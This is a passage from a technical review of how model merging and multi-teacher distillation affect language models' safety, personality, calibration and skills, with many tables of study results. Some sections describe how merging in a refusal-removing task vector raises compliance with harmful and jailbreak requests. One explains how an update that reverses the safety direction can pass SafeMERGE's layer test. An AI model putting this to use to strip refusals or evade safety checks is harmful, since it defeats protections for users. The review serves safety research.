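| TIES, evolutionary search on specialist and safety data | 78.1% | 96.0% |

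One misaligned model clearly lowered the safety of a merge but did not always make it unsafe. Without safety data, every merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH was less safe than a random draw, and some were less safe than MAmmoTH alone. But every merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM was safer than a random draw, although OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study.

Larger merges could do worse than any of their components. On their own, Mistral, MAmmoTH and the mathematics model WizardMath gave safe responses 65% to 92% of the time, but a TIES merge of them tuned only on specialist data did so 49% of the time. Hammoud and colleagues also tested a public merge of seven models with more than 3,000 downloads. Its components gave safe responses 61.8% to 93.0% of the time, and the merge did so 53.0% of the time. A weighted average of the components' rates can't be lower than all of them, so simple blending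 doesn't explain this result. A single bad component doesn't explain it either, because three of the seven scored about 62%.

### Why both results can hold

Merging can weaken a component's protective behaviour as well as its harmful behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà measured harmful answers to ordinary questions. One component in their experiment gave such answers, and merging it with a benign partner weakened that behaviour, which made the model safer. Hammoud and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests. In the pairs they merged, one component had a stronger tendency to refuse, and merging it with the specialist weakened that tendency, which made the model less safe.

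The studies also set the mixing weights differently. Zhou and Rodolà tested fixed weights, while Hammoud and colleagues searched for settings that gave good specialist performance and reported the most accurate merges. Such a search can favour an unsafe specialist. Even in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, 45% to 62% of the broad misalignment remained when the benign partner had only a 20% share.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how refusals change with the mixing weight. They gave two ordinary chat models the task vector of a model modified not to refuse, and counted how many of 400 harmful requests the result complied with. For Qwen, compliance rose from 20% without the vector to 26% with a weight of 0.2, 46% with 0.6, and 61% with 1. For Llama, it rose from 17% to 54% over the same range. A harmless mathematics update did not raise compliance in Qwen or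 Llama, but it did in Mistral, which already complied with 48% of the requests. A component can therefore weaken another model's refusals without being misaligned itself.

Merging more components can dilute refusals further if only one of them has learned to refuse. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged a safety specialist with specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following and languages. At their largest model size, 4 billion parameters, and using each specialist's checkpoint with the best validation loss, the plain average refused 25.5% of harmful requests and TIES refused 53.5%. TIES shrinks a lone specialist's changes less than a plain average does, which may explain the difference. A greedy soup refused only 23%, and the paper notes that choosing components by accuracy may exclude the safety specialist.

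Adding components also makes a merge less safe when several of them share a weakness, because they no longer dilute it. Three of the components in the seven-model merge had similar safety scores, but we can't tell from those scores alone whether they failed on the same prompts. A merge with only one safety component doesn't always lose that component's refusals. In the merge by Choudhary and colleagues, a refuser with a much larger update overwhelmed the harm grader.

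### Choosing merge weights with safety data

Hammoud and colleagues proposed treating refusal as another skill for the merge to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the components answer them, and the software keeps one refusal for each question. The components also write questions and answers in their own specialities. An evolutionary search then chooses the merge weights and other settings to minimise

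L = L_safety + α · L_specialist,

where each term is the merged model's average loss on one set of answers. With α at 0.3, the search raised safe responses in the biology merge from 79.8% to 96.0%, while accuracy rose slightly from 73.2% to 73.6%.

The method can only use what the components already contain. In the science merge, it reached 78.1%, about the same as a random draw and well below Mistral's 91.5%. In the three-model TIES merge, it reached 76.6%, compared with 76.5% for a grid search that used no safety data. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and scored the final models.

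### Repairing selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, address a different problem, in which fine-tuning on a useful task has weakened a model's refusals. They train a second adapter on harmful requests with safe responses, then mix it into only some layers of the task model. To choose the layers, they subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version, which gives a matrix V for each layer. If ΔW is the layer's task update, the test is

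ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW).

A layer fails if ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose safety training changed a layer only along its first direction, and the task update is (3, 4). The part of the update in that direction is (3, 0), so ρ is 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the layer fails and the software mixes in the safe layer.

Djuhera and colleagues applied this to four models, each fine-tuned separately on mathematics and on medical questions. Across the eight cases, the share of harmful responses on one test fell from 12.5–28.3% to 7.5–11.1%. Task accuracy improved or stayed within half a percentage point of the fine-tuned model's.

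However, the layer test can pass updates that oppose the safety direction because its formula drops the sign, although Djuhera and colleagues say it catches them. In the example, an update of (−3, 0) directly reverses the safety change, yet it has a ρ of 1 and passes. SafeMERGE worked on fine-tunes that had weakened safety by accident, but this doesn't show that it would catch a component that deliberately removes refusals.

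Ma and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with their own repair, which removes the part of an update that lies along a known refusal direction. They describe SafeMERGE as deleting layers whose updates lie along that direction, but the published rule is nearly the opposite. Their repair cut the modified Qwen merge's compliance from 46% to 18% without reducing mathematics accuracy. On another uncensored model, whose update lay in a different direction, it cut compliance only from 47% to 45%.

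### Penalising unsafe directions

AlignMerge builds protection into the merge itself. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, choose the merged update δ to minimise

Σ wₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖²_G + a‖P δ‖²_F + b · [max(0, A_min − A(δ))]².

The first term keeps δ close to the components' updates Δₖ, and on its own would give their weighted average. The second penalises movement in the directions P that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts. The last applies a penalty if an alignment score A falls below a chosen minimum. The matrices G and F measure how sensitive the model's outputs are to movement in each direction.

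Suppose the average update is 1 in a safety-sensitive direction, where G is 9 and F is 4. If a is 1 and the last term is inactive, δ minimises 9(δ − 1)² + 4δ², which gives δ = 9/13, or about 0.69. In a direction that doesn't affect safety, δ stays at 1. The penalty pulls the merge back towards the reference model, so it helps only if that model is reasonably safe.

On Llama 3 8B, Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge gave toxic responses 8.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% for plain averaging and 6.1% for the safety model used as a component. AlignMerge scored 79.6 on reasoning, and plain averaging scored 78.4. Toxicity rose to 14.7% without AlignMerge's second term and to 13.9% without its last, so both terms seem to help. The developers ran these tests themselves, and their comparison with SafeMERGE again describes a different layer rule from the published one. The paper also credits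 Hammoud and colleagues with showing that individually safe models can merge into a highly misaligned one, but Hammoud and colleagues' main experiments included specialists that were already much less safe.

Another repair, *LED-Merging* (2025), shows that making a merged model safer can still greatly reduce its skill. When the method merged a safety model with a code model, the rate of harmful compliance was 14.75%, compared with 61.25% for the code model alone. But in a merge with a mathematics model, accuracy was only 52.4%, compared with 79.0% for the mathematics model alone.

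Passing a fixed set of harmful prompts is also weak evidence that a repair has worked. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama merges with a harmless mathematics update complied with about 10% or fewer of the direct requests at a weight of 0.6. On public jailbreak prompts, the Qwen merges complied 66% to 76% of the time and the Llama merges 22% to 24%. Much of this weakness can come from the reference model. Gemma complied with 64% of the jailbreak prompts before any merging. After a merge with the mathematics update, it complied with 60% of them, but only 2% of the direct requests.

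## Can a merged model's character be predicted from its parts?

Suppose a developer merges two models that handle refund requests, one agreeable and one blunt, and gives the agreeable one 30% of the weight. The simplest forecast is that the merged model will be 30% of the way from blunt to agreeable. This forecast can fail if agreeableness barely changes until the weight passes some threshold and then jumps, or if other traits, such as honesty, change along with agreeableness.

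A steady change inside the network can produce a jump in behaviour. Suppose the logit for apologising, relative to not apologising, rises linearly with the weight, from −4 to 4. The merged model then apologises 2% of the time at a weight of 0, 12% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.75 and 98% at 1. Averaging many answers in a questionnaire can hide such jumps, because they may occur at different weights for different answers.

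Misaligned behaviour often changes abruptly. Merging a misaligned model with a benign one reduces the misalignment by much more than the benign model's share of the merge, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier research that found sudden transitions as the size of a low-rank update changed. How sharply behaviour changes can also depend on the test. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) reports merges of a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form answers. Most features of the merged models' reasoning changed smoothly with the mixing ratio, but the changes were moderate on one set of science questions and sharp on a set of mathematics problems.

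### Adding one personality trait, then five

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested the forecast on the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait. Adding each copy's task vector to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2 gave 200 merged models. They interviewed each merged model with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

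The correlation between a vector's strength and its trait's score was above 0.9. This is good evidence that the strength controls the trait, but weaker evidence that the trait changes in proportion to it. Over evenly spaced strengths, the correlation would be 0.87 if the trait jumped from its lowest to its highest level at the halfway point, and 0.97 if the whole change happened in the middle half of the range.

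The table shows the scores when the researchers added or subtracted each vector at full strength.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
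| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but in their results it lowered all five traits. This is probably because subtraction also removes a conversational style that all ten vectors share. They use this to explain why the models also began to answer with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings.

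Suppose, for example, that the high-openness vector is (3, 2) and the low-openness vector is (3, −2), where the first number is chattiness and the second is openness. Subtracting the low-openness vector adds 2 to openness but removes 3 from chattiness, and a model that doesn't talk about itself may still score low on openness. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.38 although their traits are opposites. The real vectors all had similarities above 0.3.

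Control was weaker when Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one for each trait. The average correlation fell to 0.58, or 0.65 when DARE first dropped random entries from the vectors. Describing the desired personality in the prompt achieved 0.83. They attribute the drop to interference between overlapping vectors, and the improvement with DARE supports this explanation. But they also had to keep each strength between 0.1 and 0.4, because larger totals damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. If the scores are equally noisy in both experiments, that narrower range alone would cut a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.4. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how much the traits interfered.

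Opposite trait vectors can also have uneven effects on another model. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a Korean version of Llama raised its extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44, while adding the low-extraversion vector lowered it only to 3.00.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

In the example with chattiness and openness, subtracting the low-openness vector from the high-openness one gives (0, 4), which changes only openness. Fierro and Roger use this subtraction in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They fine-tune two copies of a model on a narrow set of examples, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. They then use the difference between the two copies' weights as a direction to add to a model or subtract from it.

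They used weight steering to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and compared it with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the network's activations while it runs. On questions unlike the training examples, weight steering often had a stronger effect before it began to damage the model's general abilities. In particular, it was better at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. It also reduced sycophancy that a model had picked up while learning another task, while preserving the improvement on that task.

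Part of the difference between weight steering and activation steering may come from the different functions they can express. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block of a network that receives x and outputs x + F(x). Changing the block's weights changes only F(x), while steering activations after the block acts on the whole sum. This doesn't explain why weight steering reaches further on sycophancy in particular, and reaching further doesn't make the size of the effect predictable.

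Fierro and Roger also tried to detect misalignment from the weights. They built an "evil" direction and measured its cosine similarity to the updates from various fine-tunes. Updates from data known to cause emergent misalignment were usually more similar to it than updates from harmless data. A developer could in principle screen a component this way before merging it, even if its misbehaviour never appears in tests. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

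It is unclear whether one direction would catch most harmful updates. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared how medical, financial and sports fine-tunes shifted a model's activations, and found a similarity of 0.90 after removing what the shifts had in common with generic ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27 between the misaligned directions from four kinds of data. They adjusted for activations varying much more in some directions than others. Without that adjustment, one pair's similarity was 0.57 instead of 0.04, so the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

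A direction present in a model's weights may not determine its behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning sometimes removed much of the direction's effect on behaviour, although it reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average and never more than 2%.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

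A merge can also combine traits that developers usually want together. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five copies each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data. They trained three copies of each model for a single trait (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness) and two for helpfulness plus one of the other traits.

Training for one trait changed others even before merging. Harmlessness training raised Mistral's score on a safety test from 78.1 to 85.4 but lowered its honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0. The table compares two merges of the five copies with the average of the copies' own scores. DELLA-TIES randomly drops entries from each update, keeping larger ones more often, and then elects signs as TIES does. The refusal test, OR-Bench, checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Higher scores are better on every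 test.

| | Range of components | Mean of components | Plain average of weights | DELLA-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 53.3–56.0 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama, safety | 89.8–92.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama, refusals | 22.0–58.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 | 70.0 |
| Mistral, honesty | 50.6–65.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 56.1 |
| Mistral, safety | 74.8–85.4 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Mistral, refusals | 60.8–86.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

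The plain average always scored within 3.5 points of its components' mean, so a developer could have predicted its score fairly well from that mean. The same prediction would have been 32 points too low for DELLA-TIES on Llama's refusals, where the merge scored far above its best component.

Yang and colleagues average the safety and refusal scores into one harmlessness score. DELLA-TIES raised Llama's harmlessness score from 59.1 to 79.0, but the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The merged model scored lower on the safety test than the original model (91.2) and all of the components.

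They conclude that merging is better than training one model on mixed data. But for each of the two original models, only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixed-data model on their combined measure. Only two methods, their own and TSV-Merge, did so for both. TSV-Merge had lowered accuracy when Hitit and colleagues merged public fine-tunes.

Nadaf made a similar comparison with harmful data about code, medicine, finance and sports. Adding four single-subject adapters together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6 nats, less than three of the four adapters did alone. Training one adapter on all four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats. The adapters' effects did not add up in the merge, but this measure is a poor guide to harm, because training on four harmless subjects raised it by 115.2 nats. When Nadaf subtracted the rise in the log-probability of aligned answers,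 the net rise was larger for the merge than for joint training.

### Between a base model and its instruction-tuned version

Mixing a model with its own earlier version gives a cleaner test, because it involves only one update. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and their released instruction-tuned versions. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% sure of its answers but right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6.

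Instruction tuning made every model in the main comparison overconfident. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's calibration error on a knowledge test rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Some mixtures of a model's versions from before and after tuning were more accurate than either version. The table gives two examples from Llama 3.1 8B, where the weight is the instruction-tuned model's share of the mixture.

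| | Base accuracy | Instruct accuracy | Merged accuracy | Instruct calibration error | Merged calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test, weight 0.9 | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| Science test, weight 0.7 | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The accuracy gains are small, and choosing the best weight on the same test exaggerates them. The gains were larger for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, whose best merges beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 points.

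The proportional forecast is much more clearly wrong for calibration. If the error rose in a straight line, it would be at least 0.178 at a weight of 0.9 and at least 0.224 at 0.7. The merged models' errors were less than half of those values, which means that much of the overconfidence appears only as the weight approaches 1. Softmax could produce this pattern even if the logits changed in proportion to the weight.

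Toxicity also rose as the mixture approached the base model, although no merge was less safe than the base model itself. Weights above 1 ruined performance, whereas personality vectors still worked at twice their original strength. A developer therefore can't assume that the safe range for one update applies to another.

Theory is of little use for predicting a merged model's traits. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that merging two models from the same base gives a loss at most slightly above the worse model's, but a low loss doesn't determine how polite the merged model is.

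### The same data can produce different components

All these forecasts start from components that researchers have already tested. A component's training data alone is much less informative. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same code, only 0.3% were. The adapters moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

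Misalignment also depended on the adapter's size, falling from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses the persona as a shortcut. But the effect varied with the model and the data. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned.

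An attempt to prevent misalignment can also make it worse. While fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, the researchers steered its activations away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs, while steering in random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. If fitting the data takes 5 units of the persona and steering subtracts 4, the weights must supply 9, and all 9 remain when the steering stops.

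Nadaf instead removed the persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model's activations throughout training, so the model had nothing to compensate for. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice.

Neither of these experiments involved merging, but they matter to anyone who merges public models. People merging models can't tell from a label such as "fine-tuned on insecure code", or from a note that the developer steered the model away from misalignment, whether that component will contribute a misaligned persona, a narrow coding habit or both.

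### From traits to goals

The best-supported forecasts are that adding one personality vector to a model with 8 billion parameters moves the corresponding trait in the intended direction, and that simply averaging the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gives honesty and safety scores near the mean of the component models' scores. Forecasts are much less reliable for combinations of several personality vectors, for calibration, and for merging methods that select or enlarge updates. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

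Even a perfect forecast of a trait would predict only a behavioural tendency. The first pair of refund models showed that a merge can keep a tendency to pay while reversing one component's ranking of the other options, and trait scores can hide such a change. Suppose one model learned to please customers and another learned to end conversations quickly. Both give in to angry customers, so both score 4.5 for agreeableness, and every mixture of them might too. But the scores can't be used to predict what a mixture will do when a customer wants a long explanation instead of a refund.

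## What does a student learn from several teachers?

Instead of merging two refund models, a developer can train a third model to imitate their answers. This method, called distillation, avoids some difficulties of weight averaging. The student learns only from the teachers' outputs, so the models can have different architectures and the order of their hidden units doesn't matter.

### Soft targets

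An ordinary training label for a refund request gives only the correct option, while a teacher gives a probability for every option. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) calls these probabilities soft targets. Soft targets carry more information than a label because they also show which wrong options are nearly right.

A confident teacher's soft targets look almost like labels. For example, softmax turns logits of 8, 4 and 0 into probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 4, the same logits give 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student has to reproduce the whole ranking.

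When the teacher is an ensemble, the student is usually trained to match the average of the members' probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of a speech-recognition network from different random weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio segments correctly, and the ensemble classified 61.1%. A student the size of one network reached 60.8%, keeping most of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation at run time.

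*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how one network can hold what several learned separately. Suppose a picture of a car usually shows wheels, windows and headlights. A network that happens to learn wheels first will soon classify nearly all the training pictures correctly. The remaining error is then too small to teach it much about headlights, and it memorises the few pictures without wheels. Other networks start from different random weights and learn other features, so the ensemble recognises more cars than any member does.

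A student trained on labels could also learn to recognize cars by their wheels alone. But if a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble will give "cat" a slightly higher probability for that picture, and the student can't reproduce this without learning about headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove the result for artificial data with several features per class, so it is uncertain how much of the gain in real networks comes from this effect. The explanation also assumes that all the teachers have learned the same task, which isn't true if one has learned to keep customers and another to cut costs.

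### Imperfect copies

Students often match their teachers less closely than their test scores suggest. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found large differences between students' and teachers' predicted probabilities, even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher exactly. They attribute much of the gap to optimisation, since training tends to stop well short of a perfect match. A closer match did not always make the student more accurate. Developers can't assume that a student that scores as well as its teachers will also behave like them on untested inputs.

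A student that copies the teachers' average prediction perfectly still doesn't learn whether they disagreed. If one teacher gives "pay" 90% and another gives it 10%, the target is 50%, the same as when both give it 50%. The original ensemble could use the disagreement to send the first case to a human, but the student can't tell the two cases apart. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) addresses this by training the student to predict both the mean of the teachers' probabilities and how they vary.

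### Who writes the training text

A language-model student can learn from replies its teachers wrote or replies it wrote itself. With several teachers, the two methods produce different combinations of the teachers.

A developer can pick a teacher at random for each request, have it write the reply, and train the student to make that reply more probable. If teacher i has distribution pᵢ and is picked with probability wᵢ, the average loss is, up to a constant, Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, q), where q is the student's distribution. The linear pool, Σ wᵢ pᵢ, minimises this loss. A linear pool over whole replies requires the teachers' weights to shift from token to token, and the student learns these shifts too.

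In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and each teacher gives probabilities for each next token. If every teacher scores every reply and the loss is Σ wᵢ KL(q, pᵢ), the student approaches the logarithmic pool of the teachers. Developers usually treat the text written so far as fixed when they compute the gradient, so the pool combines the teachers' next-token probabilities rather than their probabilities for whole replies.

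The two refund models disagreed almost completely. A student trained on their answers would pay 45% of the time and refuse 45% of the time, while one trained on its own answers would offer a voucher 84% of the time. These figures assume that the student can represent the pool and that training reaches the minimum loss.

### One teacher for each kind of task

Many technical reports of 2026 describe a variant called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. A developer makes several copies of one model and trains each for a different domain, such as coding or conversation, mostly by reinforcement learning. A student, usually from the same original model, then writes replies to prompts from all the domains. The teacher for a prompt's domain scores the student's reply, and training minimises

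L(θ) = E [Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎), π_T(x)(· | x, y₍<t₎))].

Here x is a prompt, y is the student's reply, y₍<t₎ is the part written before token t, and T(x) is the teacher for that prompt. E averages over prompts and replies.

The loss for any given prompt includes only one teacher, so a student that minimised the loss perfectly would write code exactly like the coding teacher and chat exactly like the chat teacher. Each teacher alone determines the student's target in its own domain. This is similar to a routed system, except that the routing happens during training and no router remains afterwards.

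The loss does not determine what the student does with inputs outside every teacher's domain. Two students could match all their teachers perfectly and still behave differently on those inputs, depending on their starting weights and on how far changes learned in one domain spread to others. Suppose the coding teacher learned to finish every task and the chat teacher learned to ask before spending money. Neither teacher has scored a reply to a customer who wants a script that issues refunds, so the student might finish the script and run it, or ask first.

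### Three systems

KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that combines five experts, for software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The developers first train the student on text generated by the experts, because on-policy training, which uses the student's own replies, was unstable on long tasks. As a reply grows longer, it may become unlike anything in the teacher's training data, making the teacher's probabilities unreliable.

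To limit this, KwaiKAT compares the most probable next tokens of the student and the teacher, and gives the teacher's score less weight when the two lists have little in common. If the overlap stays low for long enough, KwaiKAT drops the rest of the reply from training. The rule may also discard useful corrections, because overlap can be low when the student is following a bad plan that the teacher would abandon.

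The finished model scored 65.2 on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2 but ahead of the three other models in the comparison. KwaiKAT says that distillation avoids the severe losses merging can cause, where improving one skill damages another. But the paper doesn't compare the student with its five experts, so we can't tell how much of each expert's skill the student kept.

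Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven teachers. Six were trained by reinforcement learning, and the software-engineering teacher was trained by supervised fine-tuning. Each teacher scores only the token that the student wrote. If the teacher gives that token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the training signal is ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write it. The signal is negative if the teacher's probability is lower. This estimates the same divergence with less compute but more noise.

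One of these teachers specialises in long documents and in declining to guess. During its training, a correct answer earned 1 point, a partial answer 0.666, no attempt 0.333 and a wrong answer 0. The mathematics teacher had no such rule, so whether the student declines to guess at a hard mathematics problem depends on how far it applies the first teacher's habit to mathematics. On a test of factual knowledge, the student scored 71.6 for avoiding false answers. This was one of the higher scores in the comparison, but Motif Technologies compared the student with other companies' models, not with its teachers.

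Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) does make that comparison. Beam has 501 billion parameters and learned from two teachers: an agentic expert for reasoning and multi-step tasks, and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The table gives some of the scores, and a dash marks a score missing from the comparison.

| | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Student |
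|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The agentic expert supervised all the coding and mathematics prompts, and the alignment expert supervised all the conversation and safety prompts. For some other tasks, Reflection AI picked the teacher at random for each reply. The two experts were equally likely to be picked for long documents and instruction following, while the agentic expert had a 60% chance for some tool-use tasks.

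Drawing a teacher at random trains the student toward a logarithmic pool of the teachers. The student writes the reply whichever teacher is drawn, so over many draws its loss at each token is the weighted average of the two reverse divergences. Suppose the agentic expert would run a risky command 90% of the time and otherwise ask first, while the alignment expert would run it 0.1% of the time. With a 50–50 draw, the student that minimizes this loss runs the command 9% of the time, and with a 60–40 draw favoring the agentic expert, 19%. Under random dictatorship, the rates would be 45% and 54%. The alignment expert's very low probability acts as a near-veto, but only on tasks that it helps to supervise.

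Reflection AI also tested for "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt is worded. The researchers hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes failed to respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment expert. The researchers conclude that some of the agentic expert's behaviors are deeply ingrained. Because the test only put reasoning into conversation, it provides little evidence about whether the alignment expert's caution carries over into coding.

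### Why the starting point matters

On-policy distillation can barely teach a student something it almost never does. Suppose the teacher pays half the time and offers a voucher half the time, while the student offers a voucher once in 10,000 requests. If the student learns from the teacher's answers, the gradient on the voucher's logit is 0.5. If it learns from its own answers with the reverse divergence, the gradient is only 0.0009, because the loss weights each option by the student's probability. Both losses have the same minimum, but training with the second may take far too long to reach it.

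Kim, Jang and colleagues observed this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter language model (*No Pain, More Gain*, 2026). They trained five teachers from one reference model, using supervised fine-tuning for medicine, law and tool use, and reinforcement learning for finance and instruction following. Reinforcement learning usually keeps a teacher closer to its starting model. The table shows how three ways of starting the student affected its scores after distillation. Recovery is the share of each teacher's gain over the reference model that the student kept, averaged over the five domains.

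| | Finance | Medicine | Tool use | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 59.1 | 69.5 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Teacher for each domain | 75.0 | 80.7 | 66.7 | 100% |
| Student started from the reference model | 74.3 | 69.1 | 7.9 | 43% |
| Student started from the average of the teachers | 74.7 | 72.7 | 11.4 | 54% |
| Student first fine-tuned on the teachers' text | 71.1 | 73.9 | 31.6 | 59% |
| Repeated merging | 74.0 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 87% |

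In repeated merging, the researchers' own method, the student starts as the plain average of the teachers. After every 25 training updates, the method adds 0.3 times a teacher's task vector for each domain in which the student has recovered 60% or less of that teacher's gain. Recovery was 79% when the same total amounts were added at the beginning, but 23% when they were added only after distillation, so the merge mainly helps by preparing the student to learn.

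The starting model with the highest scores did not always give the best result after distillation. For tool use, a student fine-tuned on the teachers' text scored higher at the start than one of the merged students, but lower after distillation. Kim and colleagues' partial explanation is that a teacher gives more useful guidance when the student's text is easier for it to continue well. When teachers had to complete replies begun by a student, they did better with the merged student's openings than with the fine-tuned student's, even where the merged student's own scores were no higher.

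The recovery figure depends on how we average. Dividing the student's total gain by the teachers' total gain gives about 95% instead of 87%, because tool use accounts for nearly half the total. The student kept only 63% of the medical teacher's gain, which neither figure shows.

### Is the on-policy step needed?

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares merging with on-policy distillation and with offline distillation, where the student learns from text the teachers generated. The six specialists had drifted far from their shared 35-billion-parameter starting model. Here, recovery is the student's total gain divided by the specialists' total gain.

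| | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct replies | 70.48 | 11% |
| Plain average of the weights | 70.96 | 24% |
| Offline distillation | 70.96 | 24% |
| Ordinary MOPD | 71.17 | 30% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42% |
| Repeated merging with MOPD | 72.95 | 80% |
| Full method of Liang and colleagues | 73.57 | 97% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

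On-policy training had only a small advantage over offline distillation, and did worse than TIES, which needs no training. But the specialists' whole gain was 3.57 points, so the gap between 30% and 42% is less than half a point on the tests. The researchers also used undisclosed internal tests for four of the six skills. They note that when specialists stay close to the starting model, earlier work recovered most of the gains with simpler methods, either merging or careful offline fine-tuning.

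Their own method starts from the average of the student and all six specialists, then trains on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't. After this stage, before a short final round of merging and training, recovery was 91%. It fell to 71% when training started from the unmerged student, and to 77% when prompts were chosen at random, even though random prompts brought the student's probabilities closer to the teachers'. The student and the specialists probably agree on most random prompts already, so matching the specialists there teaches the student little. As in the study by Stanton and colleagues, a student language model can imitate its teachers more closely without becoming more skilled.

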